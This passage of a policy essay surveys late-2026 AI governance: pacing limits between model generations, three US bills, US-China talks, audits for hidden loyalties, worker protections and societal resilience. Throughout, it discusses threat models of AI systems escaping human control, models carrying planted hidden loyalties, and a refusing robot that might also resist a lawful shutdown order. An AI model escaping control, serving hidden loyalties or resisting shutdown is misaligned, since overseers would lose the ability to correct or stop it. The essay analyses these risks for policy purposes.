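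Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, which would allow up to 26 generations a year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says the wait may get longer. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

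In a memo published the same day, 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. They warned that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding. But according to Parekh, they proposed no role for government and no means of enforcement.

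David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Sacks argues that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but makers of small custom models cannot. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its late-2026 rate, but all the revenue of a start-up that earned $20 million.

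Lawmakers could avoid much of this by exempting small developers. In an earlier 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed mandatory testing only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. But as training comes to need less computing power, dangerous models may fall below any fixed threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also burden more small companies.

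Sacks's charge has more force as a warning about who writes the rules, because Anthropic would gain if Congress chose tests it already passes. Karpf thinks people should take Amodei seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power. Amodei's plan would take away some of that power by letting an agency overrule him.

The agency could stop training runs, and the government could use that power to punish companies it dislikes, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests. A president could approve only developers who promised him loyal models. Amodei therefore wants a defined administrative process that rules out arbitrary, secret decisions. Courts would have to enforce that process against the president, and a head of state could already stage an AI-enabled coup more easily than a company leader could.

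**The bills in Congress.** Lawmakers had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, and none had become law.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised), from Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
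| SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | The government can limit how fast capabilities grow |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, Ripon Advance reported in July (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his press release on Targeted News Service.

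The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, but it is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Maloy. Its sponsors promised civil penalties for violations and "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Mowshowitz considers liability vital but not enough by itself, and agrees with Amodei that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

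Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal because it deals directly with AI that builds better AI. Regulators could require "meaningful human oversight" of development, which would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately. Even with a 90-day wait between models, a developer could build about six generations of models in those 18 months.

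The White House is using the voluntary approach it began in September. Its SI Force, named for superintelligence, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

American rules would not bind Chinese developers, but Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American models and could steal American algorithms, so slower American progress would leave them less to learn from. This is plausible for companies that mostly follow American ones, but slowing American companies would give little protection against a Chinese company that can advance without their help.

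The US and Chinese governments have agreed on very little that anyone could check. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned this.

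Even a binding promise to keep AI under human control would not settle which humans should control it. A country where one man commanded every armed robot would still meet the promise. A British proposal for a global pact based on the same principle, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed, has the same gap. A treaty that required many people to take part in military decisions, and gave them the right to refuse, would protect against both AI escaping human control and a coup.

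### Checks inside companies and governments

Davidson and colleagues propose limits on what people in charge can do with AI. Developers would train models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone plant a hidden loyalty in an AI system. They would write similar limits into government contracts. Government AI would not serve partisan interests, armies would buy systems from several suppliers, and nobody could direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

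Auditors would look for hidden loyalties by examining models, their training data and their training code. Security measures would have to stop senior executives as well as outside thieves from using a model without its safeguards. Several independent groups would also have access to the most capable models. A legislature, for example, could then use AI as good as the president's to examine the president's actions.

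Audits help against escape as well as coups, since a search for goals that someone planted may also find goals that arose by accident. Shared access is riskier because each additional user could misuse the model. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own machines, where they can withdraw a user's access.

Training AI to refuse orders creates a more difficult conflict. A robot that refuses to fire on protesters protects people from a usurper, but if it can disobey its commander, it might also disobey a lawful order to shut down. Designers could try to build a system that can refuse to act but never resists being switched off. A usurper could switch off an army of such robots but could not make it fight for him. He might try to retrain the robots, so they would also need to be secured against that.

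Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections before seizing power. They expect some, such as automatically enforced terms of service, to be harder to remove. But the Pentagon replaced Anthropic when it disliked the company's terms, so enforceable terms would have to apply to every supplier a government could use. Davidson and colleagues think leaders have a reason to accept such checks now, while none of them knows who would win a struggle for power.

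None of this would do much about gradual disempowerment. A ministry could pass every audit, obey every rule and still replace all its staff.

### Keeping people necessary, or paying them

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests slowing the replacement of workers through training grants, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paying job. He accepts that these policies would make the economy less efficient, but expects AI to produce enough growth to make up for the loss.

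Competition would make such incentives more expensive as AI improved. Suppose a worker costs her employer $60,000 a year and AI could do her job for $20,000. A $40,000 subsidy would remove the employer's financial reason to replace her. If the price of AI falls to $1,000, the subsidy must rise to $59,000, and the government is then paying nearly all of her wages. She keeps her job but can no longer strike effectively.

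If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, Amodei would support long-term payments, such as a basic income funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains. He also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give people assets of their own. Payments would maintain living standards without forcing companies to use slower methods, so they should survive competition better than limits on automation. But the payments would make people dependent on whoever controlled the government. Shares in a capital account would be harder to take away than a monthly payment, as long as courts still protected property.

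Governments could also keep people politically necessary by reserving certain jobs for them. Human judges could decide criminal cases, human officials could sign eviction orders, and human soldiers could authorise attacks. Anyone planning a coup would then need their cooperation. Courts do not compete with foreign courts for customers, so a country could probably keep human judges even if they were slower. An army that required human decisions might lose to one that did not, which is the main reason to doubt that soldiers would keep this role without an international agreement.

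### How the remedies compare

The table has separate rows for keeping people necessary and for compensating them, because the two have very different effects. Most of the entries are inferences, since nobody has tried these remedies with AI capable of replacing people.

| Remedy | Rule by a small group | Escape by AI systems | Drift that nobody chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national or international project | More likely, especially with a national project | Less likely if the project uses the extra time well | Developers stop racing, but users still compete |
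| Many developers and open weights | Less likely, unless a ruler already commands the machines | More likely and harder to reverse | Less dependence on one supplier, but more competition |
| Regulation and a slower pace | Companies have less power, governments have more | Less likely if the rules reach every dangerous developer | People have more time to respond |
| Checks inside companies and governments | Less likely while the checks last | Audits help, but wider access may not | Little effect |
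| Keeping people necessary | Less likely, because people can refuse | People can more easily switch AI off | Less likely if the policy survives competition |
| Compensating people | People depend more on whoever pays them | Little effect | People keep their income but may lose influence |

### Resilience instead of central control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are wary of any remedy that keeps powerful AI in a few hands. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that society should get better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from harm, regardless of who has AI. They doubt that governments could stop the technology from spreading and think that trying would concentrate power. If everyone relied on a few approved models, a flaw in one could also affect thousands of services at once.

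Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defences close to where the harm would occur. A model that writes a persuasive email usually has no information about whether the email is for an advertisement or a fraud. An email provider can check who sent the email and how many other people received it, and a bank can question an unusual payment. These defences work whichever model wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour stronger democratic institutions, protection for whistleblowers and better reporting of incidents.

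They updated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They now describe AI as transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they do not assume this leads to superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects, and call societal resilience the most neglected defence.

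The best reply is that organisations may adapt too slowly to defend themselves. In late November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. VandeHei and Allen report that the attack requires an impractical amount of computing power, but that cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency group. The US National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptography standards. One model can find a weakness in days, but banks, hospitals and telephone companies may need years to replace their encryption, and an attacker could exploit that delay if the attack became practical before they finished.

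Resilience also requires that enough of society survive to recover. A city can recover from a power cut, but courts and newspapers may not recover after a ruler has replaced the army with loyal robots. Slower AI development would therefore make resilience more useful by giving defenders time. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that if a developer's rivals are a few months behind, holding back a model gains only a few months. Those months would still have some value, though having so few makes it urgent to prepare now.

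### What helps against all three

Keeping enough people able to run essential services without AI, and free to refuse orders, has the broadest benefits. Officers who still command troops can refuse to join a coup. Engineers who can operate a power grid by hand can disconnect an AI system that has escaped control. Staff who understand their ministry's work can take decisions back from AI, and the government has reason to listen to them because it needs them. Using AI from several suppliers would make this easier, since a failure or betrayal by one supplier would affect fewer systems.

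Outside inspectors can also help if they check for each kind of loss. At an AI company, they can search for hidden loyalties and test whether models try to escape. To catch gradual disempowerment, they would also have to visit the organisations that use AI and check whether anyone there could overrule it. Several independent bodies should share this work, because a single inspectorate could conceal a president's abuses or do one company's bidding.

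Both measures cost money, and a firm that adopted them when its competitors did not could lose business. Bank regulation is a precedent for imposing such costs on all competitors. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, which makes failure less likely but can reduce returns. Each bank can afford this more easily because its competitors must do the same, and since 1988 the Basel accords have set common minimum standards for banks in many countries. Those standards did not prevent the financial crisis of 2008, partly because banks found ways around them. A rule that hospitals or armies must be able to work without AI would need surprise tests, because managers might otherwise evade it by keeping the required staff but letting their skills disappear.
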